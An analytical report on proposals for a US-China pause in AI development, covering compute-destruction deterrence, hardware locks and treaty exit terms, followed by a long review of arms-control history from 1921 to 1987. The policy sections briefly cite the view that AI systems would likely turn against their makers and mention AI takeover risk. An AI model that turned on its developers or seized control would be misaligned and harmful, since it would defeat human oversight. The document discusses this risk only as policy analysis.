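The plan also lets computing power grow. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much by 2033 as when the pause began, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase lets AI improve its successors about five times as fast. On that estimate, progress that would have taken a year when the pause began would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

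### Would anyone pull the switch?

Plan A would keep the United States and China to a pause by letting each destroy the other's computing power. The United States would build nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the rival government. The project calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

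Forethought doubts that inspectors could detect a breakout within days, or that the victim could destroy the data centres before the cheating side moved its models elsewhere. But its main doubt is whether a government would order the attack. By the logic of nuclear deterrence, China should not destroy American data centres, because the United States would then destroy China's. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which could quickly replace the lost computing power. By then, most of the physical economy might depend on those factories and robots.

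This is the credibility problem in Gan's Proposition 3. A country in his game answers a breakout by racing because racing gives it a payoff of 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. If destroying both countries' data centres would give it 0.8, it would still race, so the threat of destruction would not deter a breakout. Only a government that thought the race very likely to end in disaster would prefer destruction, and every later government would have to think the same for the threat to stay credible.

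The switch could also cause trouble while both sides comply. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that radar can show whether a rival has launched missiles, but experts might disagree about whether it has started a dangerous training run. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might also use the switch to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute. The essay also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements before they reach this point. In the scenario, when a Chinese company makes a risky discovery, the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree to ban it. One of the plan's creators replied that the group had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better procedure, but considers even this loose arrangement much safer than the current race.

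Forethought leans towards the opposite design, which freezes the growth of computing power and lets AI improve slowly through better software. In Gan's model, the response window would then stop shrinking. But better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and AI improved through software may be harder to understand than AI improved through more computing power. Forethought would still start with the freeze because it is easier to reverse. Governments can build more data centres later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones.

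### Who gains from Plan A

Plan A would give China access to American research and time to catch up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Washington is most likely to reject the terms that would attract Beijing. If the terms preserved a decisive American lead, China would see the deal as a way to contain it. Friedman concludes that verification can't help if no division of the gains is acceptable to both sides.

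Forethought illustrates how much the United States would concede. Before the deal, the United States would have about 80% of the world's computing power and China 8%. By 2040, the US share would fall to 35% and China's would rise to 20%, and both countries would have the same algorithms. If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would be far better placed to win the race than it is now.

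The reply to this objection is that racing is worse for the United States too. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn against their makers. He adds that superintelligence could help a president become a dictator, which gives Americans another reason to want a deal. Forethought partly agrees, since it thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination.

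Whether the reply works depends on how dangerous the leader thinks the race is. In the earlier example, a leader with an 80% chance of winning could expect 82 points from a race without a catastrophe, and an equal pause was worth 60 to each side. But Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A, which reduces the 60 to 51. The leader should accept an equal deal only if it thinks the race carries a risk of catastrophe above about 38%. Kokotajlo puts the risk well above that level, while a president who calls fear of AI a hoax puts it far below.

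China might not want the deal either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, robots and many other technologies. It doubts that being eight months behind in one field would lead a confident rising power to accept such an intrusive agreement. The plan's creator conceded that the case for China joining is much weaker if China catches up or doesn't see the danger of a small gap, but argued that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

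According to Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project's members put the chance that governments adopt something like its plan at 5% to 20%. Friedman reports that the project's estimate is a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. He would start with narrow duties, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse.

### Verification alone, or locks in the hardware

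Plan A's encrypted permissions are one form of enforcement through hardware. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes such enforcement as one of two ways to back up a limit on training. The signatories could hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and stop a violator by withholding them. The second way is monitoring alone, under which a government that caught a violation would have to respond with sanctions, an appeal to the UN Security Council or a race of its own. Finke expects great powers to comply with a monitoring-only agreement mainly to protect their reputations.

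A working lock would make a breakout less attractive in two ways. First, it acts at once, while a country that relies on restarting its own programme may need months. In Gan's example, eliminating a two-month delay makes the pause last until month 18.9 instead of month 10.9. Second, a lock can leave the country that cheats with less than it would get from a race. If a discovered breakout were worth 0 to that country instead of 1.0, the required chance of catching it would fall from 32% to 22%.

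But a lock makes joining much riskier, because a rival could use it to shut down computers that hospitals and banks depend on, even if no one has cheated. With inspections alone, the worst a rival can do is spy or walk away. A determined cheat might also disable the lock before breaking the pause, and the other side would find out only when it tried to use the lock. Locking only the largest training clusters would put less of the economy at risk, but it would work only if a cheat couldn't move its training to other chips.

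### Ways out of the agreement

Governments will also ask how they can leave. Finke argues that exit terms matter more in an AI treaty than in most others, because a state's view of the risks and benefits may change quickly. A treaty that is too hard to leave will attract fewer members, and those that join may break it in secret when they change their minds. A lawful exit is less dangerous than a secret violation because it gives the other side warning.

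Finke examined eight agreements or groups of agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none sets conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover a single member leaving early. An AI pause needs terms for both cases, since most supporters want development to resume once it is safe.

A council of experts could decide when the pause should end. But governments may weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts, and would have to hand them a decision of enormous value. A fixed end date is easier to check and accept, though companies would spend the last months preparing to race and lobbying against renewal.

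Fixed terms may have another advantage, based on Gan's example, in which either side's breakout initially takes 12 months to become decisive. If a pause lasted 11 months, the other side would restart on schedule before a breakout became decisive, even if nobody had detected it. The two sides could then renew the pause, but only after checking that neither had secretly advanced. Later terms would also have to be shorter, because after a year of growth in computing power a cheating follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up.

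Finke recommends a pause of fixed length, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming development. Members could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken about that long, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly began to catch up. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study have longer notice periods.

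A short notice period for withdrawal suits the leader better than the follower. A leader that expects to win a renewed race can threaten to withdraw whenever it wants better terms, while the follower has more to fear from a collapse. The follower may therefore insist on a longer notice period, or on keeping enough computing power to race if the leader withdraws.

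## What does arms-control history show about negotiating from strength?

Amodei modelled his speed limit for AI on SALT, the American-Soviet arms talks. A common account of those talks is that the United States got a treaty because it was building a weapon it could trade away. Such a weapon is a bargaining chip, something a state pursues, or says it is pursuing, in order to give it up in return for something else. The United States negotiated from strength, or tried to, several times between 1921 and 1987, with results ranging from large cuts in weapons to no agreement.

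### The Washington Naval Conference

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships and battle cruisers. The United States had the money to win. According to the U.S. Navy's historians, President Wilson's 1919 building plan would have added more than 50 first-line vessels to the American fleet, which would then have surpassed Britain's.

On 12 November 1921 Wilson's successor, Warren Harding, and his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington. In *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Harding and Hughes (1921) listed the ships that each navy would scrap, although most delegates had expected generalities.

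| | Ships to scrap | Tonnage | Relative strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | about 846,000 | 10 |
| Britain | 23 | about 583,000 | 10 |
| Japan | 17, plus 8 planned ships it would not build | about 449,000 | 6 |

The American list included 15 unfinished ships, on which the United States had already spent more than $330 million. All three navies would then build no capital ships for ten years. Hughes said that no power should make such sacrifices alone, so the United States would scrap nothing unless the others agreed. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (April 1922), reprinted by Teaching American History, put the ships to be destroyed at over half of the three navies' combined tonnage, including ships under construction.

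At the Washington Naval Conference, Japan wanted a ratio of 10 to 7. *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985) follows the bargaining through Japanese diplomatic cables, which Herbert Yardley's American codebreaking office was reading. On 28 November Tokyo told its delegates to avoid a clash. If they could not get 10 to 7, they could accept 10 to 6.5, and after that 10 to 6, provided Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu* and the other powers agreed not to strengthen their Pacific bases.

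By mid-December the two sides had settled on roughly those last terms. Japan accepted the 10 to 6 ratio and kept the *Mutsu*, while the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000.

Historians disagree about how much the cables mattered. The CIA's *Reader of Gentlemen's Mail*, a review of a biography of Yardley, credits them with getting Hughes his ratio. Markle argues that they mostly confirmed what Hughes had already decided. Hughes proposed 10 to 6 before Tokyo sent its list of fallback positions, and he never moved from that ratio. The American ambassador in Tokyo was also reporting that the Japanese government wanted a deal and would not back an extreme position.

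Markle's evidence is stronger on where the ratio came from, but the cables probably made it easier to hold firm. In the base example, a leader that knows the follower will accept 21 points can safely refuse to offer more, while one that has to guess risks losing the deal by asking for too much.

American strength affected Japan's calculations. Japan was spending up to a third of its national budget on warships. On 1 December its chief delegate, Kato, warned Tokyo that if the conference failed, Japan would face a naval race that would leave it with less than the 60% it was resisting. In the bargaining model's terms, Japan's no-deal payoff was worse than Hughes's offer.

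However, the United States was less able to continue the race than Kato feared. Two senators on the American delegation had said there was no chance that Congress would fund the navy's plans for a larger fleet and stronger Pacific bases. Hughes therefore gave up ships and fortifications that the United States might never have finished. Japan still made concessions in return because Kato expected to lose a race.

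Munson notes in *ONI and the Washington Naval Conference of 1921-1922* that the conference has a poor reputation because it failed to prevent the naval race before the Second World War. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. Even so, the ten-year halt was a far larger concession than either government has yet discussed for AI.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb, a greater advantage than it had ever had at sea. It proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. An early American draft, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added penalties that no country could veto.

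Under the American plan, the United States would give up its atomic bombs in stages as international control took effect. The Soviet Union wanted to abolish the bombs first and to keep its veto. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others. A UN commission approved the plan on 31 December 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed it in the Security Council and conceded nothing.

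Carnegie Endowment (2005) gives reasons on both sides. Stalin was close to having his own bomb and would not accept a plan that might preserve the American advantage even briefly. Truman and Baruch would not compromise, and a growing number of American officials wanted to keep the monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, argued that the Soviet Union would need many years to catch up.

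These different expectations alone could have prevented a deal. Suppose a year without a bomb is worth 20 points to the follower and a year with one is worth 50, with an annual discount factor of 0.9. If the follower expects to have a bomb in three years, refusing the plan is worth the same as a steady 42 points a year. If it expects to need 15 years, refusing is worth only 26. An offer worth 30 points a year would look high enough to someone who shared Groves's view but too low to Stalin. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

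Stalin may have been unwilling to sign anything. David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, reports that Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* concludes slightly more cautiously from the Soviet documents that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable.

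Historians still debate whether the United States seriously expected the plan to pass, according to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*. If neither government wanted a deal, the plan's failure is weak evidence about whether a more generous offer would have worked. It is better evidence that even a monopoly gives little leverage over a rival that expects to end it soon.

### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

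By the time of SALT, a Soviet build-up had reduced American superiority in nuclear weapons to rough parity, according to a U.S. Department of Defense history. The Soviet Union was ahead in anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. It was building a system to protect Moscow, and the United States was trying to catch up.

In 1969 President Nixon proposed an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system called Safeguard. He argued that the Soviet Union could destroy America's land-based missiles in a first strike, a claim the CIA disputed. According to Time magazine, an almost evenly divided Senate approved Safeguard that August, and Nixon traded it away in 1972. That year's ABM Treaty allowed each country only two sites and banned systems based at sea, in the air or in space.

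Nixon's Safeguard ABM system can't explain why the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate, although people who cite it as a successful bargaining chip believe it does. The two governments agreed to hold the SALT talks in July 1968, before Nixon took office, and only the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them, according to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Nixon and Arms Control*. Earlier American ABM plans may have contributed to the Soviet decision. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) partly supports the bargaining-chip view, describing the wish to prevent an ABM race from speeding up the missile race as a powerful reason for Moscow to start SALT.

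Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger also did not plan the trade they eventually made. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* reports that they originally wanted a limited defence against accidental or small launches, and that the treaty was much stricter than Kissinger had intended. In 1970 the United States offered to limit ABMs to national capitals. Kissinger apparently expected a refusal, according to another National Security Archive account. But Soviet leaders had concluded that an ABM race was not in their interest, and the offer let them keep the system around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger spent the next year or so trying to get more sites than their own proposal allowed.

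Congress had also left the United States with little to lose by giving up Safeguard. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of talking points defending the agreements, says that the full system could not get through Congress "under any circumstances" and that a four-site version had support mainly as a "bargaining chip". Because the notes were meant to defend the agreements, they may understate what the United States gave up, but the close Senate vote also suggests that support for Safeguard was weak.

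Two sides can bargain away a weapon if it would harm the rival more than it would benefit its owner. Suppose a weapon would harm the rival by 20 points and benefit its owner by 5 points after its cost. The rival would concede up to 20 points to stop it, and the owner would accept anything above 5. If the owner's legislature has only a 25% chance of funding the weapon, a deal is still possible, but the concession falls to between 1.25 and 5 points. If the weapon gains so much support at home that its owner values it at 25 points, no concession would be acceptable to both sides.

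To trade away a weapon in negotiations, a government needs its rival to believe that it will build the weapon, but it also has to be willing to stop. Safeguard met the second condition much better than the first. The Soviet Union therefore probably did not concede much in exchange for limits on it, especially since Soviet leaders already preferred tight limits.

The United States led in MIRVs, separate warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target. It was already fitting them to its missiles, and it kept them out of the agreements. The talking points presented this as a success because the agreements interrupted Soviet programmes while American ones continued. However, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* argues that Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how fast the Soviet Union would develop MIRVs, and so gave it a chance to overtake the United States. The Soviet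 missiles were larger and could carry heavier warheads, and they became a serious threat to American land-based missiles. The United States might have got more in return for a MIRV ban in 1970 than at any later time.

### The cruise missile

In 1972 the United States announced that it would develop a long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft that flies low enough to evade radar. Some officials saw it partly as something to trade in the next round of SALT. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger complains that critics at home objected to every new system and that the government had cancelled or delayed several, which left him little to bargain with.

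But the cruise missile soon had supporters who wanted to keep it. In 1977 the analysts Robert Pfaltzgraff and Jacquelyn Davis published a study subtitled "Bargaining Chip or Defense Bargain?". A passage collected by Arms Control Wonk (2010) estimates that the missiles would force the Soviet Union to spend $10 billion to $15 billion on air defence, money it would otherwise put into offensive weapons. America's allies wanted the technology too. At a NATO meeting that December, European governments worried that the new treaty would stop the United States from sharing it, according to the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II*.

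Cruise missiles were also hard to limit, because nobody can tell a missile's range or warhead type by looking at it. The negotiators moved the issue into a protocol to the SALT II treaty of 1979 that would expire in 1981. Before the end of 1979, NATO had decided to deploy hundreds of cruise missiles in Europe. In terms of the earlier example, the missiles' value to their owner had risen from 5 towards 25 while the diplomats were still negotiating.

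### NATO's missiles and the INF Treaty

The Soviet Union led the contest over medium-range missiles in Europe. In March 1976 it began deploying the SS-20, a missile with several warheads and a range of 5,000 kilometres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Euromissile Showdown* (2020). NATO answered in December 1979 with its "dual-track" decision. The alliance would deploy 572 American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and in the meantime it offered the Soviet Union talks to limit such missiles on both sides.

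President Reagan later proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have any intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap missiles it had already deployed, while NATO would have cancelled a planned deployment. The Soviet Union refused, and its negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived. But in December 1987, Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all of both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

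CSIS's *A New Euromissile Crisis?* gives the usual account, in which Soviet SS-20 missiles upset the military balance, NATO threatened to restore it, and the INF Treaty proved NATO right. According to the historian Stephan Kieninger, the policy's supporters believed that lasting arms control had to begin with a build-up, and Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, thought that strength lost its meaning without a purpose in negotiation.

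The other account gives most of the credit to Gorbachev. After taking office in 1985, he unilaterally halted nuclear tests, and in January 1986 he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. The National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) argues that this proposal prepared the way for the treaty. War on the Rocks notes that William Taubman, Gorbachev's biographer, plays down the influence of the American build-up on Gorbachev's decisions.

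The timing suggests that Gorbachev was the reason for the deal. Before he took power, the Soviet Union had faced the threat of NATO's missiles for four years and then the deployed missiles for more than a year, and it had rejected the zero option throughout. But the missiles probably shaped the deal's terms. Without them, Gorbachev would have had no comparable Western missiles to ask for in return, and he might have kept some SS-20s or removed them at his own pace.

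The National Security Archive's *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* reports that the decision also helped worsen East-West relations. Some people in Moscow saw it as the "last drop" that left them with nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan two weeks later. Granieri's *It's Only Easy in Retrospect* says that the deployment helped destroy détente, the earlier relaxation of tensions, and warns against treating the treaty as inevitable.

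According to *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*, allied governments had formally declared NATO's missiles necessary but lacked the political will to rule out trading all of them away. When Gorbachev accepted the zero option, some of those governments were dismayed. But Reagan had made the offer in public, and he stood by it.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Reagan would not trade the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme he announced in March 1983 to develop missile defences, some of them in space. The United States had not yet built any of these defences, but the Soviet Union feared that it could not match American technology. Soviet officials also worried that the United States could use such weapons to attack. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, thinks historians have neglected this second fear.

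According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Gorbachev proposed at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 that the United States and the Soviet Union halve their long-range nuclear weapons and remove medium-range missiles from Europe. In return, both countries would promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for at least ten years and would test missile defences only in laboratories. By the end of the summit, Gorbachev and Reagan were discussing the abolition of all nuclear weapons.

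Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree on the word "laboratory". Reagan wrote in his diary, quoted by Christopher Klein, "The price was high but I wouldn't sell." He saw SDI as a way to protect people from nuclear weapons, so no reduction in Soviet missiles could fully replace it for him. Gorbachev saw no sense in cutting weapons on Earth if the United States was free to start a new arms race in space.

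Even if Reagan had accepted, the deal might not have held. The National Security Archive, which published both sides' records, concludes that abolition would have needed "an exceptional level of trust" that neither side yet had.

Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, examined official Soviet documents and found that SDI worried Soviet leaders but was not decisive in advancing the negotiations. Podvig (2013) called it "counterproductive as a bargaining chip", because in the mid-1980s the Soviet Union began several projects for new long-range missiles that could defeat a missile defence. Reagan's senior officials later said that the challenge of SDI helped to end the Cold War. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, also believed that it had played some role (Potomac Institute, *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*), but he and the officials had an interest in thinking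 so.

Later events support Podvig. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a deal on medium-range missiles, and the INF Treaty followed within the year. SDI may have helped bring him to Reykjavik with a generous offer, but the United States gained nothing directly by refusing to trade it. SDI never produced a workable defence, so in hindsight Reagan passed up a 50% cut in long-range weapons to protect something of little military value.

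### When strength produced terms

| Advantage | Could the rival match or counter it soon? | Would its owner give it up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American shipbuilding, 1921 | No | Yes, if the others also scrapped ships | A treaty with the American ratio |
| Atomic monopoly, 1946 | Yes, with its own bomb | Only in stages, after controls began | No agreement |
| Safeguard, 1969–72 | Yes, it had its own system | Most of it, since Congress doubted its value | Strict limits on both sides |
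| Cruise missile, 1970s | Only with expensive air defences | Less and less | A temporary protocol |
| NATO's missiles, 1979–87 | It already had more missiles | Yes, under the zero option | Both sides scrapped all of them |
| SDI, 1983–87 | Partly, with new missiles | No | No new limits on SDI |

The clearest difference between the treaties and the failures is whether the side with the advantage was willing to give it up. Hughes scrapped American ships, Nixon gave up most of Safeguard, and Reagan removed the missiles from Europe. In each case the rival accepted limits on the same kind of weapon. By this test, American chip controls would provide leverage in negotiations only if the United States were willing to lift them.

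How long the advantage would last also matters, but it explains less. Japan expected to fall further behind and accepted a ratio it disliked, while Stalin expected to catch up and refused. But Soviet leaders later signed the ABM Treaty when they already had a missile defence, and the INF Treaty when they had more of the missiles it banned, because they wanted those limits for their own reasons.

The same is true of Japan, which needed to repair its budget. In all three successes, the rival already had something to gain from a deal, so strength seems to have shaped the terms more than it created the wish to agree. The cases can't show this conclusively because there are only six, all involve the United States, and five come from its rivalry with the Soviet Union.

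NATO's success also took eight years from the decision to the treaty and required a new Soviet leader. The United States leads China by less than a year, so it probably can't count on having that long.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The governments in these cases owned the weapons they traded. Hughes could offer to scrap the American navy's ships, but a president can't simply offer to stop the work of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The government would need legal power over all of them, and Meta kept going in 2026 while its rivals paused. China's government has more control over its companies, so it may find it easier to keep a promise and may doubt that an American president can do the same.

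AI is also far more valuable to its owners than battleships and missiles were. Giving up those weapons saved money, and Japan could stop spending up to a third of its budget on warships. A pause in AI would hold back an industry in which OpenAI alone takes in about $50 billion a year. In the example of the tradable weapon, commercial value raises the minimum that the owner would accept for giving it up. If the owner of an AI programme would lose 30 points of business by stopping it, and the rival would be spared only 20 points of harm, the rival can't offer enough to secure a halt. The companies' investors and customers would also defend AI at least as strongly as the armed forces and allies defended the cruise missile.

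Many proposals for controlling nuclear energy started from the fact that it had both civilian and military uses, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, their study of what the Baruch Plan can teach about AI. But in 1946 nobody was selling nuclear power to the public, whereas AI companies already have hundreds of millions of users.

Military strength was also easier to count. Hughes used the tonnage of capital ships to measure a navy, and other governments could see a battleship under construction. But he left naval aircraft out of his proposal because navies could easily adapt commercial aircraft for war. Twenty years later, carrier aircraft sank battleships and dominated the war in the Pacific. SALT limited missile launchers but not MIRVs, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. A limit on computing power could similarly push developers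 to get more out of each chip.

Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to naval tonnage, but it is a poor measure of the American lead over China. In Forethought's figures for Plan A, the United States has ten times as much computing power as China before a deal, yet most estimates put Chinese models only six to eight months behind. If negotiators followed Hughes and froze each side's existing strength, China would have to accept a tenth of American computing power even though its models were nearly as good. Japan resisted a limit of six-tenths of American tonnage until it got a freeze on Pacific fortifications, so China would probably demand much more in return for accepting a tenth.

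## What does arms-control history show about holding back first?

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to slow the nuclear arms race without waiting for a treaty. One side would make a series of limited concessions and invite the other to respond. He called this Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT.

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes his six rules for these concessions:

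- Begin with small risks and take larger ones only as the opponent reciprocates.
- Vary the concessions, from science and trade to law and disarmament, and make them in different parts of the world.
- Don't let the opponent predict what the next one will be.
- Make them only with a sincere wish to reduce tension.
- Announce each one publicly in advance, as part of a declared policy, and invite some response.
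- Continue for a considerable time, even if the opponent does nothing.

Under the first and last rules together, a state keeps making small concessions even without a response, but doesn't make large ones. Repeating a small concession raises the overall chance of a response, but each failure makes the next attempt less likely to succeed. Suppose a leader sees a 50% chance that the follower will never respond, and otherwise each concession has a 40% chance of getting a response. A single concession then succeeds 20% of the time, and at least one of three succeeds 39% of the time. If all three fail, the leader should be 82% sure that the follower will never respond, and a fourth has only a 7% chance of success.

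Osgood later added more protection against an opponent that takes advantage, according to Bidgood in *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021). She also cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that a rival may reciprocate small concessions but still cheat when the stakes are higher, and that nothing in GRIT prevents this.

*Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) compares GRIT with two alternatives. In tit-for-tat, a state makes one concession without asking for anything and makes another only if the rival responds. In conditional reciprocity, a state says what it wants in return for holding back and does so only if the rival provides it. A conditional AI slowdown would be an example of conditional reciprocity.

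### Osgood's idea in the laboratory

In one experiment, 96 people played a game against a programmed opponent that at first cooperated half the time. It then announced a conciliatory policy to some players and followed it, retaliating occasionally. With the others, it kept cooperating half the time. In the last set of rounds, it always cooperated with everyone. The experimenters expected the announced policy to produce more cooperation, even from players who moved second and could safely exploit the opponent. The results supported GRIT.

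Another experiment tested whether a player has to look tough before making peace. People penalised a programmed opponent, which retaliated by the same amount, by a different amount or not at all. The opponent then sent them a series of honest promises to cooperate. Those who had faced equal retaliation cooperated more at first than those who had faced a different amount, but the difference soon faded. An opponent that had never retaliated did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally.

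These results count against the view that a state must show strength before its concessions can work. However, the players risked only points in a game, and their opponent always kept its promises, which governments don't always do.

Bunn and Holloway also cite statistical studies of how the superpowers responded to each other. The studies found GRIT much more effective than tit-for-tat, because a single concession with no request attached rarely overcame bureaucratic inertia.

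### The hydrogen bomb and the first test moratorium

In 1952, ten years before Osgood's book, a State Department panel led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer suggested that the United States postpone its first hydrogen bomb test and seek an agreement that neither superpower would test one. Such an agreement would not have needed inspectors, because other countries could detect so large an explosion from far away. The United States would have lost some time, but it could have tested soon after any Soviet violation. The Truman administration went ahead with the test on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

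Nobody knows how Stalin would have responded to American restraint. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen it as either a trick or a sign of weakness.

Between 1953 and 1961, Nikita Khrushchev unilaterally cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. According to Bunn and Holloway, the Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda and as an economic necessity, and did not reciprocate. Khrushchev did want more workers for farms and factories. He also kept threatening the West with missiles, which made the cuts less reassuring. In 1961, after Kennedy increased American forces during the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev abandoned his latest round of cuts.

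A halt to nuclear testing got a better response. In March 1958 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing, but reserved the right to resume if other nuclear powers continued. Eisenhower halted American tests that November on similar terms. Both governments gave up the chance to prove new weapon designs. But they also had a reason to stop that was unrelated to trust. An American test in 1954 had spread radioactive fallout over a wide area, and public protests were growing.

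The two sides hoped the moratorium would help them negotiate a permanent ban, but they could not agree on inspections. In 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing and blamed France, which had begun its own tests the year before. Kennedy soon resumed American testing too.

The collapse made later restraint less believable. More than twenty years afterwards, Reagan administration officials still remembered how abruptly Khrushchev had resumed testing. According to Jack Matlock, an American ambassador to Moscow, they were determined "never to be taken in again".

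### Kennedy's speech

In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy called for a relaxation of tensions in a speech at American University in Washington. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't either. The United States gave up little, because it could still test underground.

The Soviet Union paused its own tests, and Khrushchev accepted a treaty that still allowed underground explosions, a major change in the Soviet position. Clinton St. Quarterly reports that he also ordered a halt to strategic bomber production within five days of the speech. The two governments agreed on an emergency communications link that month and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August.

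The exchanges continued after Kennedy's death. Both governments froze their military budgets and cut production, or planned production, of nuclear material for weapons. They also withdrew about 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops from Germany. According to Russia Matters, Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example", and nobody verified the steps, though the two sides discussed each one informally beforehand. The exchanges ended after Khrushchev lost power in October 1964 and the war in Vietnam escalated.

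Supporters of GRIT often cite these events as its greatest success, but it isn't clear that Kennedy was following Osgood. Harvard's Belfer Center says Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and Bidgood notes that it appears in the catalogue of his papers. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he himself had not heard of GRIT until many years later, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Kennedy's offer was also conditional, whereas Osgood wanted the first steps to go ahead regardless.

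The Cuban missile crisis may explain more about the 1963 test ban treaty than Kennedy's speech does. McGuire argues that nuclear talks between the superpowers had produced nothing substantial before the crisis, and that the crisis gave both governments a lasting sense of responsibility for preventing catastrophe. He adds that Chinese leaders have had no similar experience. If he is right, the same speech two years earlier might have achieved little. But the crisis alone didn't produce a treaty, since talks on a complete test ban failed again over inspections between the crisis and the speech.

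The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought the thaw stalled partly because of its own success. The Soviet Union began to offer its own initiatives, and the United States had to respond or appear to reject the thaw. West Germany objected, and Kennedy's administration did not want to make further concessions just before an election year. A state that makes the first concession can decide how large it is, but has less control over what others ask for next.

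### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon unconditionally renounced biological weapons and ordered the Defense Department to plan the disposal of existing stocks. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, found that the United States gave up little by doing so. The army had shown that biological weapons could work on a large scale, but it had only a limited stock. Nixon's scientific advisers considered them slow, unpredictable and of little use on the battlefield, and the United States already had a large nuclear arsenal. Nixon also kept the country's chemical weapons, which officials valued more.

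Nixon had other reasons to act. Scientists were protesting against American chemical and biological weapons, other governments were criticising the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and officials worried that more countries would acquire biological weapons. Britain had already proposed a treaty to ban them.

The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons. By August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that it might accept a separate ban on biological weapons, and in 1971 it proposed one. The two governments released identical drafts in August 1971, and countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Nixon's decision helped start this process, but both governments also saw the treaty as a step towards the nuclear talks, which mattered more to them.

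American restraint had helped to produce the treaty, but the other main party, the Soviet Union, broke it. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued.

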